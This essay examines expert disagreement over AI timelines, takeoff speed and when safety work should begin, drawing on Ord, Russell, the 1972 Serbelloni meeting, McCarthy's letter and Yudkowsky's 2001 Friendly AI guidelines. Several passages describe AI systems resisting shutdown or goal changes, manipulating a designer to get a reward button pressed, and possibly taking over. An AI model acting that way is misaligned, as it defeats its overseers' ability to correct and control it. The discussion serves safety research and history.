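# Expert disagreement about AI timelines and the capability thresholds that make safety work urgent

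## What the experts disagree about, and why timing matters

For more than fifty years, AI researchers and people worried about the results of their work have disagreed about when machines will match human beings across most intellectual tasks, and about how dangerous such machines would be. This disagreement affects when a project that might build very capable AI should start taking precautions, such as research into keeping the system under control, tighter security, or a promise to halt at a stated point. Precautions take money and time. A project that starts decades too early may spend both on a problem that differs from the one it prepared for, while one that starts too late may have nothing ready.

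Much of the argument is about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, best given as probabilities by year. The level matters as much as the year, because the usual names for it are loose. Human-level AI is about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can handle a wide range of problems rather than just one task. Superintelligence is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Someone who expects AGI in five years may therefore agree with someone who expects superintelligence in twenty.

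Agreement on the level and the year still doesn't settle what to do. Advice about precautions rests on four judgments, which people often run together:

- When will AI of the stated level arrive?
- How dangerous will it be, and how suddenly will it gain ability?
- How much notice will a visible threshold give?
- Is work done early of any use?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, likened worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends both on when it will occur and on how long a solution takes to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. The asteroid is an easy case, though, because its date of arrival is certain and nobody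 doubts that the impact would be bad.

### Lead time, notice and the worth of early work

A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for a stated precaution once a system has it or is close to it. A precaution's lead time is how long it takes to develop and put in place. Notice is the time from when people see a system cross the threshold to when the danger arrives.

Suppose a safeguard takes eight years to develop, and AI systems will cross the chosen capability threshold two years before the safeguard is needed. A project that starts at the threshold will finish six years late, whether systems cross it in 2030 or 2090. To finish on time, the project must either choose a threshold that systems will cross at least six years earlier or start before any threshold is crossed, based on a forecast.

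Notice may also be shorter in practice, because people have to agree that the threshold has been crossed. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and plan to rope themselves together for the climb through it, but as the haze thickens around them they can't tell whether they have entered it. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would use a bit higher standard, but grants that the point is debatable. A project that had tied its safeguards to "AGI" could spend a good part of its two years' notice arguing over whether that period had begun. AI companies now tie safeguards to thresholds in their published safety policies, but mostly to abilities narrower than AGI.

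Whether to start early also depends on what early work can achieve. Suppose early work uses 1 unit of resources, the loss is 100 units if dangerous AI arrives and the project is unprepared, and the chance of dangerous AI within the lead time is 10%. Early work that is sure to succeed saves an expected 10 units, ten times what it uses. Early work that is only 5% likely to help saves an expected 0.5 units, half of what it uses. In general, early work is worth doing when *p* × *q* × 100 is more than 1, where *p* is the chance of dangerous AI within the lead time and *q* is the chance that the work helps. If *p* is 10%, *q* must also be more than 10%. Two people with the same timeline can therefore rightly give opposite advice if one thinks researchers already understand the problem well enough to make progress and the other thinks they are guessing.

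The result depends heavily on the figure of 100. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss will use a far larger number, and then even work with a tiny chance of helping passes the test. But passing this way is a weaker argument for the work than it seems, because a huge stake also raises the value of every rival use of the same effort, including the same research done ten years later with better knowledge.

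The 10% is easy to miss when a forecast is reduced to a single year. Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date is 2038, twelve years away, but the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a one in ten chance that such AI arrives within three years. Anyone planning a safeguard with a three-year lead time therefore faces the 10% chance in the worked example, whatever the median. Ord also thinks that waiting for the experts to agree won't help, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen.

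Ord made the best-developed case for delaying some work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people see distant threats poorly, a problem he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But work that expands or steers later efforts, such as recruiting people and choosing a direction, might be worth ten times as much if done early. He also gave one reason to start the research itself early, which was that some research has stages that must be done in order. He was least sure of this consideration,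 and noted that examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord assumed in the essay that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off. By his own later forecast, much of that wait is over, so the essay's reasoning now gives less support for delay. He also allowed that early research could help show whether a risk is real. One reader similarly replied that concrete research can teach things that no amount of abstract theorising would.

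Which early work is worth doing depends on the timeline too. Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* separates how likely each timeline is from how much difference work would make if that timeline came true, which it calls leverage. Detailed plans for cutting risk with existing techniques are worth most if AI comes soon. Forethought rates building up AI safety research in China higher if AI comes late, because that will probably take a long time.

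### How dangerous, and how sudden

Some of the disagreement about danger has nothing to do with speed. Russell thinks the danger comes from the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the means. The objective will leave things out because people can't write down everything they care about. A capable machine will also resist being switched off, because it can't reach its objective once it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless engineers build one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to build it in, since staying switched on is a useful step towards almost any goal.

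That answer is strong if a machine pursues one objective as far as it can. It is less clear that advanced AI must be like that. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a short history of the field, point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave that way.

People who expect a sudden rise in AI ability usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the improvements get harder to find. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit inside two years. If each takes 50% longer instead, the tenth alone takes 38 years. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. In an interview recorded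 in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord called AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous but also thought that it might not work.

In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within hours to months. In a soft takeoff, this takes years to decades. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, treats a soft takeoff as safer because people have a better chance of keeping control as AI improves. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). On his account, a slow takeoff gives governments time to react and lets developers test each more powerful system as it comes. A takeoff that lasted six months would be hard under the first definition but moderate under Bostrom's.

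The term "slow takeoff" has also caused confusion, because listeners take it to mean that AI is a long way off. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says this has led people to waste a great deal of time arguing past each other, and suggests replacements such as "hard" and "soft".

People may now disagree more about takeoff, or how fast the world would change after AGI, than about when AGI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that many people who expect AGI within a few years are calm because they don't expect it to change much quickly. Cotra asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to consider how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would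 then bring.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, and then centuries' worth of it arrives in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the loop can't start until machines also do the physical work that AI depends on, so the change takes years and people see signs of it in the physical world beforehand. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or just not slow down. She presents these as sketches of what people believe, not as measurements. A threshold such as "AI can do the work of an AI researcher" might give years of notice if takeoff is slow but only a few months if it is fast.

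Timelines and takeoff are separate judgments, but one may be evidence about the other, and writers disagree about which way the evidence points. Cotra says that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an earlier start could make a slow takeoff easier, because only a handful of laboratories now work at the frontier and they could agree to go slowly more easily today than later. The two claims are compatible, since Cotra's concerns how hard the technical problem is and the other concerns what a small group of companies might choose to do, which is much harder to count on.

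### Where the worry came from

In talks for BBC radio in 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility that machines would take over. Once machines had begun to think, he said, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a chronology of early ideas about the danger, lists this remark as the first statement that the step from thinking machines to machine rule might be quick. Turing also considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even if this worked, human beings should feel "greatly humbled". He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. His view therefore allowed for a very long timeline, the wait until machines can think, followed by a short takeoff, the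 period between then and their taking control.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden and colleagues include that proviso, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he put the odds of its arrival within the twentieth century at better than even. Three years earlier, in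 *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had guessed 1978, while allowing that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling. In 1970, as Muehlhauser records, Good wrote that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon made it "not too early to entertain the possibility", since the consequences would be so enormous. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

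This report includes the following nine cases because a written record survives of both what people expected from AI and what they thought anyone should do about it. The earliest case concerns a letter that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1972.

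## The 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni

McCarthy wrote the letter to Donald Michie, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker who directed machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh University. Michie was organising a meeting about how this research might affect society. He had spent almost two years persuading the Rockefeller Foundation to fund it, and the foundation hosted it from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archive and Michie's own papers.

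Ten men took part, including Michie. Eight of the others came from computing research or industry: McCarthy, Cordell Green (Stanford), Peter Landin (Queen Mary College), John Alan Robinson (Syracuse), Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow (Xerox), Peter Will (IBM) and Takayasu Ito (Mitsubishi Electric). Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor". The psychologist Jean Hayes Michie also attended. Her husband insisted that she was a full member, but she was not on the panel and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion, so her contribution is unknown. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

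Michie had first proposed a meeting on the "social responsibility" of people in the field, and in April 1971 he listed only threats for it to discuss: lost jobs, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and military dangers. The final title replaced "responsibility" with "implications", and the group also considered benefits. For reading, Michie chose several technical papers, Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, a critical essay by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh. Gregory, who didn't attend, argued that the most important questions were moral ones about responsibility, which nobody could settle by adding up outcomes.

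### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy wrote a letter from Stanford University on 21 April 1972 that set out his position for the meeting in eleven numbered points. Powell places him at MIT, but the letterhead is Stanford's.

He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take, because some fundamental discoveries were missing and researchers probably hadn't identified the fundamental problems. It might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and it might take five years or five hundred. He thought science-fiction stories in which robots and people live as equal partners were unlikely to come true, since a machine that equalled a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer.

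McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years gives little guidance without probabilities, which he didn't provide. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI within the first twenty years is 15 in 495, or about 3%. If each doubling of the wait is equally likely to include the arrival, the chance is about 30%, because two of the roughly 6.6 doublings between five and five hundred years fall within the first twenty. For someone deciding in 1972 whether to start on a precaution with a twenty-year lead time, the work would therefore have been ten times as valuable under the second assumption as under the first.

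Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, looked for the origin of McCarthy's range and found nothing earlier than 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. But McCarthy had already used the range in his letter to Michie five years earlier. He may once have been much more optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, that decade was nearly over by the time of the letter.

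McCarthy wasn't worried that machines would come to want freedom or power. He thought programmers would have to go out of their way to imitate human motivation, and that it was easier and better to write programs that tell people how to reach their goals within set constraints. He thought people could devise adequate safeguards for acting on a computer's advice, and that AI would help them understand the results of different policies much better than they did in 1972. To him, the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation, which he saw as part of the bigger question of what people would still want to do once they knew everything about the universe.

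McCarthy's confidence depended on how researchers reached the goal. He wanted them to work out what intelligence is and then write programs accordingly, and he expected this approach to succeed. But someone might instead build a system that improves itself in ways nobody understands, which "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". If a designer programs a machine to get him to press a reward button, controlling him may be easier for the machine than pleasing him. McCarthy added that the systems of this kind people were building at the time were too primitive to be dangerous.

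McCarthy therefore thought that policy on human-level AI could wait. By the time researchers understood such AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about where each policy would lead, and they could also ask the machine itself. Meanwhile, he saw too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. He expected the simpler AI already within reach to affect society less than computer terminals in the home. He ended by saying that the people at the conference "may just waste each other's time."

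### Testing the case for waiting

McCarthy thought people should begin making policy once researchers understood human-level AI well enough to build it. He implied a lower threshold for self-improving systems, which would require precautions as soon as they were no longer primitive. But he didn't describe what a system past that stage could do, so a project building one couldn't have used his letter to decide when to take precautions.

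Waiting makes sense if people understand a machine before they build it. But in the kind of project McCarthy warned about, a team can build a self-improving machine first and understand it later or never. AI has since moved closer to that kind of project. As Powell notes, researchers largely abandoned the symbolic approach of the 1970s, in which people write the rules, for neural networks, which learn from data. Many of the resulting programs are so hard to understand that making them explainable has become a research aim. Neural networks aren't quite McCarthy's self-improving systems, since people still decide how to train them. But a developer can train one that works without knowing how it works, and McCarthy's advice relied on developers being unable to do that.

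Knowing how to build something also doesn't mean knowing its effects. In the paper Michie gave the group, one of Gregory's examples was the horse-drawn bus, which led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. The people who made the buses understood how they worked, but to foresee the illness they would have had to think about drainage too.

Waiting for McCarthy's threshold might also leave little time to make policy. Suppose researchers work out how to build human-level AI two years before they finish building it, and a generation of computers lasts five years. Anyone who starts making policy at McCarthy's threshold then has seven years before machines far more intelligent than people arrive. One laboratory could probably write rules for itself in that time, but several rival governments might not agree on any rules by then.

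Asking the machine what to do would help only if people could trust its answers. The kind of program McCarthy favoured, which works out how to reach goals that people set, might give good advice. But a machine that has learnt to manage its designer would give whatever answer gets the button pressed. Nobody would have had to program it to want power, so McCarthy's example weakens his claim that such goals would take deliberate effort to create.

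He was right, though, that the important discoveries were still to come. Anyone drawing up detailed technical safeguards in 1972 would have designed them for programs made of rules that people wrote and could read. Most of that work would have been wasted, an example of the nearsightedness that Ord later described.

### What the group feared and what it proposed

Green's outline of the discussion includes these risks:

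- People lose freedom as machines take over their decisions.
- People lose control of complex systems because they can't understand them.
- Autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values.
- Political megalomaniacs use machine intelligence to help them.
- Democracies become tyrannical, with better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people.
- Countries compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

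The group couldn't agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computer systems into "mixed societies".

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article for *Nature*, Michie (1973) explained how city networks might become dangerous. Ordinary computing would first link the systems that run telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking, schools and hospitals. Engineers would probably later add planning and decision-making from AI developed for space and undersea robots. City dwellers could then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This danger does not require any single machine to equal a person, so it could arrive long before McCarthy's threshold. It could also come from just the sort of gradual development that McCarthy expected to be no different in kind from other advances in productivity.

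To guard against the megalomaniacs, the group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases, an idea Powell credits to Bobrow. It also considered identifying critical links in society that someone could watch. To address loss of control, the participants wanted research on programs that understand other programs and systems that understand other systems. Michie's article added procedures for auditing programs, as well as programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green also recorded the idea that computers might help check new policy proposals, which was similar to McCarthy's suggestion of asking the machine.

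Most of these were technical measures that people could have started working on in 1972. Research on programs that understand programs didn't require human-level AI, and auditing could have begun with the industrial control systems of the day. But the joint conclusion the participants signed recommended no action. They agreed that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but said more time was needed before machine intelligence would be "developed to any significant degree". They didn't say how to tell when it had reached that degree.

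Powell thinks the group predicted the risks quite accurately, citing today's arguments over competition in AI and over programs that nobody can understand. She adds that the harms came about through methods the group hadn't considered, so technical expertise can't explain the successful predictions. She suggests that the political and commercial interests behind research had changed less than the machines. If so, early work on the risks was worth more than early work on technical safeguards would have been, because the risks depended less on how the machines worked.

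### Michie's poll

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Participants were to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty, how many years would pass before machines had roughly the intelligence of an adult human, and to say whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". Powell doesn't report how they answered. But sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered the same survey in 1972, and Michie published some of the results in his *Nature* article. The research group AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, found it unclear whether Michie had run this larger poll himself, but the questionnaire Powell found among the Serbelloni papers makes it very likely that he did.

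Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, presented the answers about timing in a table, from which Muehlhauser took these shares:

| Years until human-level machine intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. No system matched an adult across most intellectual work by 2022, so the 59% who expected one within fifty years were too early.

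That is a better record than early AI researchers usually get credit for. People tend to remember forecasts like that of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median answer in Michie's poll at fifty years, longer than in almost every survey since. She counted 63 answers in the poll, while the main collection of AI forecasts has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. That collection consists of public statements, which Grace notes tend to be more optimistic. Michie's poll is therefore the best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected at the time, and it suggests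 many of them were about as unsure as McCarthy.

In 1972, about half of the AI researchers and close colleagues who answered the question called the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to improve human intellectual and cultural life, which is compatible with seeing a substantial risk of takeover.

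We can't conclude much more than that from the poll. Michie didn't explain how he chose the sixty-seven, how many people declined, or how many skipped the question on takeover. He didn't define takeover or give a timeframe for it, and "substantial" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Grace found only five possible answers on timing, so someone who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years might have rounded up to fifty. As Muehlhauser points out, respondents don't seem to have given their confidence. A person who picked "more than 50 years" might still have seen a one in ten chance of human-level AI within twenty.

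Michie also didn't publish how answers on timing correlated with answers on takeover, so nobody can tell whether the people who expected human-level AI soon were also the ones who feared a takeover, or whether the fear was mostly about a distant future. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record samples of opinion. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey about the arrival of human-level AI until 2005.

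### Whether "too early" was sincere

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their research. They speculated all week, making forecasts and listing dangers in detail, and put off only the part that might have restricted their own work. She attributes this to fear for their funding and their own hopes for what machine intelligence would do for society.

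The threat to funding came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. Lighthill (1972) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked him to review AI because the council was receiving a growing number of funding applications in the field. Lighthill approved of work on automation and of computer studies of the nervous system. He placed "building robots" between the two and thought it worthwhile only so far as it helped them. He was especially critical of Michie's research, and Michie's funding suffered. Many historians treat the report as a major cause of the slump in AI research that followed.

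Powell says that when Michie set the final agenda, he knew Lighthill's report would soon move money away from his research. She thinks this may explain why the meeting's subject changed from threats to threats and benefits. The dates partly support this. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, records that Lighthill wrote to Michie on 16 February 1972. Powell quotes a letter Michie wrote five days later, saying that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Lighthill also consulted McCarthy, Green and Robinson, so at least four of the ten participants had dealings with his review. But Lighthill dated the report July 1972, a month after the meeting, and the written reaction by Michie that Agar cites is from August. In June, Michie clearly had reason to worry about what Lighthill would recommend, but it is less clear that he already knew what the recommendation would be.

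In February 1973, with Lighthill's report about to be published, Michie printed the takeover figures and the warning about city networks in *Nature*, where anyone deciding on his grants could read them. He balanced them with benefits, such as factories that could again make one-off goods and hobbyists who could build their own houses. Powell's explanation, that Michie played down the dangers to protect his funding, may well account for the added benefits, but it accounts less well for his decision to publish the risks.

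The charge is weaker still against McCarthy. The words "too early to speculate", which Powell attributes to him, come from a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Boden used them to explain why McCarthy had refused to attend, but Powell shows from the foundation's papers that he did attend. In his letter, McCarthy speculated freely about superhuman machines, their goals and their dangers, but said that *policy* could wait. A person can honestly think that it is worthwhile to list risks but too early to make rules about them. Balfour, who did doubt in June 1972 that the time was right for such an exercise, was a banker with no AI research to protect.

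McCarthy also worked in California, beyond the reach of a British funding council, and a researcher who feared for his grants would be unlikely to volunteer that the goal might be five hundred years away. McCarthy said much the same in public after Lighthill's report came out. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he attacked Lighthill for leaving out what he saw as the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem-solving in their own right. But he agreed that AI had been only moderately successful, and he wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would express their hopes more guardedly. Nobody had found a fully general way to represent knowledge of the world in a computer, and he saw little hope of machines that could acquire knowledge for themselves until researchers made more progress on that problem. These technical reasons for thinking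 human-level AI might be far off match the ones he had given Michie before the meeting.

Powell's criticism is stronger on what McCarthy expected AI to do for society. McCarthy said that nobody knew when human-level AI would come or what discoveries it would need, yet he was sure that people would devise adequate safeguards and that AI would make the results of policy clearer. His advice to wait depended on the second belief, which is as speculative as any predicted date for human-level AI, so he seems more overconfident than insincere.

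### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie wanted to continue the work, and in 1973 he asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study with the same group. He planned to call extra witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. Balfour had warned him that the other members showed "rather little support". Michie then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants.

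As the AI researchers lost interest, he invited people from outside the field to Spetsai, including the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He also separated the planned conference from the field's regular technical workshop. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. He also proposed a course at Edinburgh on the social side of AI, with the forecasting study by Firschein and colleagues as the only preliminary reading.

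Powell's account suggests that the main obstacle was lack of interest among his colleagues, who had signed a conclusion that committed them to nothing. In 1970, Good had hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but by then the Serbelloni group had not met again.

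## The Singularity Institute's advice to AI projects in 2001

McCarthy warned in 1972 that self-improving systems might be dangerous without precautions, but he didn't describe what such a system would be able to do by the time precautions were needed. The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, tried to describe this in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins had founded it in July 2000 to create a self-improving AI that would be good for people. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that uses the organisation's later name, it published guidelines for AI projects on 14 June 2001. The next day it published the near-book-length design behind them, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

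Yudkowsky, then 21, used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that helps people and doesn't harm them once it can make real-world plans, however advanced it becomes. He ruled out safeguards that work only while an AI is stupid or misinformed, because they would fail as it improved. For planning purposes, he assumed that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He thought a superhuman AI that wasn't Friendly would probably mean total loss for humanity, even if its makers locked it in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal.

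### Why safety work had to come first

The advice starts from Yudkowsky's view that only two things determine when a hard takeoff becomes possible: how much computing power a system has and how good it is at rewriting its own source code. The amount of safety work in the system affects neither, so a project could reach the point of takeoff before its safety work was finished, or even begun.

The longer researchers take to work out how to build AI, the more computing power will be available when they succeed. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, a program that arrives fifteen years later will run on hardware about a thousand times as powerful. Yudkowsky concluded that a hard takeoff would then be possible at a lower level of intelligence and would go faster once it started. On this view, a longer timeline gives people more years to prepare but less warning of the takeoff itself.

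This reasoning also explains why Yudkowsky didn't advise projects to stop. Alex_Altair writes in *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, that more computing power lets programmers with less understanding build AI by brute force, but doesn't help anyone make that AI Friendly. Delay would therefore favour careless developers. In the contents list of his 2001 document, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside selective support.

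The argument about hardware is strongest if ideas are scarce and computing power is plentiful. A developer that already uses all the hardware it can afford has little spare for a sudden jump. A project also has some control over the two factors, since its programmers can refuse a system more computers or stop it from rewriting its code. Yudkowsky's own emergency measure, the improvements counter, relied on the latter.

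### Eurisko and the atmosphere

Yudkowsky's example of a project that took no precautions was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could create new ones and improve those it had, including those it used to make heuristics. Yudkowsky pointed out that when Lenat first switched it on, nobody knew that it couldn't become superintelligent, because no system of that kind had existed before. The idea seemed absurd only by 2001. He thought that Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk, because "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff" and no feature of the design could have steered one if it had begun.

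Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million before Trinity, the first nuclear test. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague named Marvin later wrote a paper with calculations showing that the fire couldn't sustain itself. Yudkowsky thought the question deserved a paper because a risk to the whole planet is always worth taking seriously. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, which easily justifies a few physicists' time. As far as he knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk, and he found that disturbing.

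The example is a flawed model of checking first, because the paper with the full written proof is from 1946, after the Trinity test in July 1945. Physicists had looked at the question before the test, but less formally.

A bigger difference is that physicists had equations for how heat spreads through air. Yudkowsky named the two factors behind a hard takeoff, but nobody had an equation that would turn them into a threshold, so Lenat couldn't have written the equivalent paper. People learned about Eurisko by running it, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning the result applied only to that program on the computers of its day. The same design on much faster hardware would be a new test, and *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, a later post on LessWrong, proposed rebuilding the program with modern open-source tools. One commenter objected that this approach led only to AGI and not to Friendly AI.

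Since nobody could calculate the threshold, Yudkowsky's advice was to have something in place well before it. How much depended on the project.

### One step ahead

Yudkowsky thought the amount of safety work a company should do depended on how well its AI could improve itself, how intelligent the AI was, how intelligent the company expected it to become, and how much computing power it used. Most commercial software needed very little, since no company would want a data-mining program to argue with the chief executive that layoffs might be unfriendly.

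The Singularity Institute had two rules for a company that seriously believed its AI might one day exceed human intelligence. The first concerned structure, meaning how the AI's goals work, such as whether it can accept that one of them is mistaken. The company should build each structural feature one step before the AI needs it to keep developing safely. The second concerned content, meaning the AI's knowledge of which actions help or harm people. The company should include the 10% of the content that gives 90% of the benefit.

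The Institute intended to do far more than it advised other projects to do. It would work two or more steps ahead, try for the last 10% of the benefit even though that takes 90% of the effort, and have its AI avoid anything that looked the least bit unfriendly. Yudkowsky called this goal "supersaturated Friendliness", meaning as much safety structure and content as the AI could usefully hold at its level of intelligence. He said the Institute would do more because it was deliberately trying to build a superhuman AI and, as a nonprofit, didn't have to produce anything for sale.

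The second reason concerns what companies would accept. A superhuman AI built by a company would be just as dangerous as any other, so if a company built one first, the world would have to rely on the lower standard. Yudkowsky admitted that a company which had followed his rules and then found itself in a hard takeoff would have "a lot of work to do" before it was even nominally ready, and might not have time to do it.

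He didn't expect this to happen soon. He thought no commercial system in April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, and the commercial rules were mainly for forward compatibility, which means avoiding designs that would be hard to make safe later. For example, if every smaller goal in a system comes from a single top-level goal, programmers can later turn some of the smaller goals into independent habits. Starting with independent habits and uniting them under one goal later would be much harder. A choice like this takes little effort at the beginning and affects everything afterwards, so it resembles the steering work that Ord later thought worth doing early, even if detailed research could wait.

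The rule's weakness is that it measures the head start in stages, which vary in length. Suppose a safety feature takes eighteen months to build, and an AI's first three stages last four years, two years and one year. A company that starts each feature one stage ahead will finish the first with two and a half years to spare and the second with six months to spare, but it will finish the third six months late. If AI speeds up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected, later stages will be shorter, and a one-stage head start will give the company the least time when the features are hardest to build.

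### Which ability calls for which safeguard

The stages were abilities, and Yudkowsky matched them with structural features. His names for the features are hard to understand, but the ideas can be explained more simply.

| Once the AI can… | it should already… | Yudkowsky's term |
|---|---|---|
| resist changes to its main goals, or work out that changing them would defeat them | treat those goals as guesses that may be wrong, and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones | external reference semantics |
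| make decisions that depend on why the programmers' statements are good evidence | know what shapes the programmers' moral views, so that it can spot their mistakes | shaper/anchor semantics |
| imagine a crisis in its own basic principles, where such a crisis would do harm | accept that the design of its goal system could be wrong, as well as the goals | causal validity semantics |
| show any real general intelligence | have all of these features working together, with a full understanding of the moral reasoning behind its goals | |

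The first feature addresses a problem with fixed goals. If an AI's goals are correct by definition, any change to them conflicts with them, so a capable AI has a reason to resist. If the goals are guesses, a correction is useful information. Suppose an AI is 80% sure that an action is good for people, and a programmer who is right 95% of the time tells it that the action is bad. By the rules of probability, its confidence should drop to about 17%. An AI that started out 100% sure would stay that way whatever the programmer told it.

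The second feature is the source of that evidence. In Yudkowsky's simplest lesson, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that a finger slipped. From this the AI can learn that the typed words are only a sign of what the programmer meant. Later it can learn that a programmer's opinion may also be mistaken, for instance because it rests on a factual error. Without this step, the AI would assume that anything a programmer thought was right.

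The third feature can't be built very early, because an AI can't doubt the design of its own goal system until it knows that it has source code and where the code came from. But it needs the feature in full once it can understand its own architecture. The programmers have to do the work between those two points, so starting years ahead wouldn't help much. An AI that learned about itself quickly might pass from the first point to the second in a few days. Most arguments about when to start safety work, including McCarthy's case for waiting, assume that projects can choose the timing.

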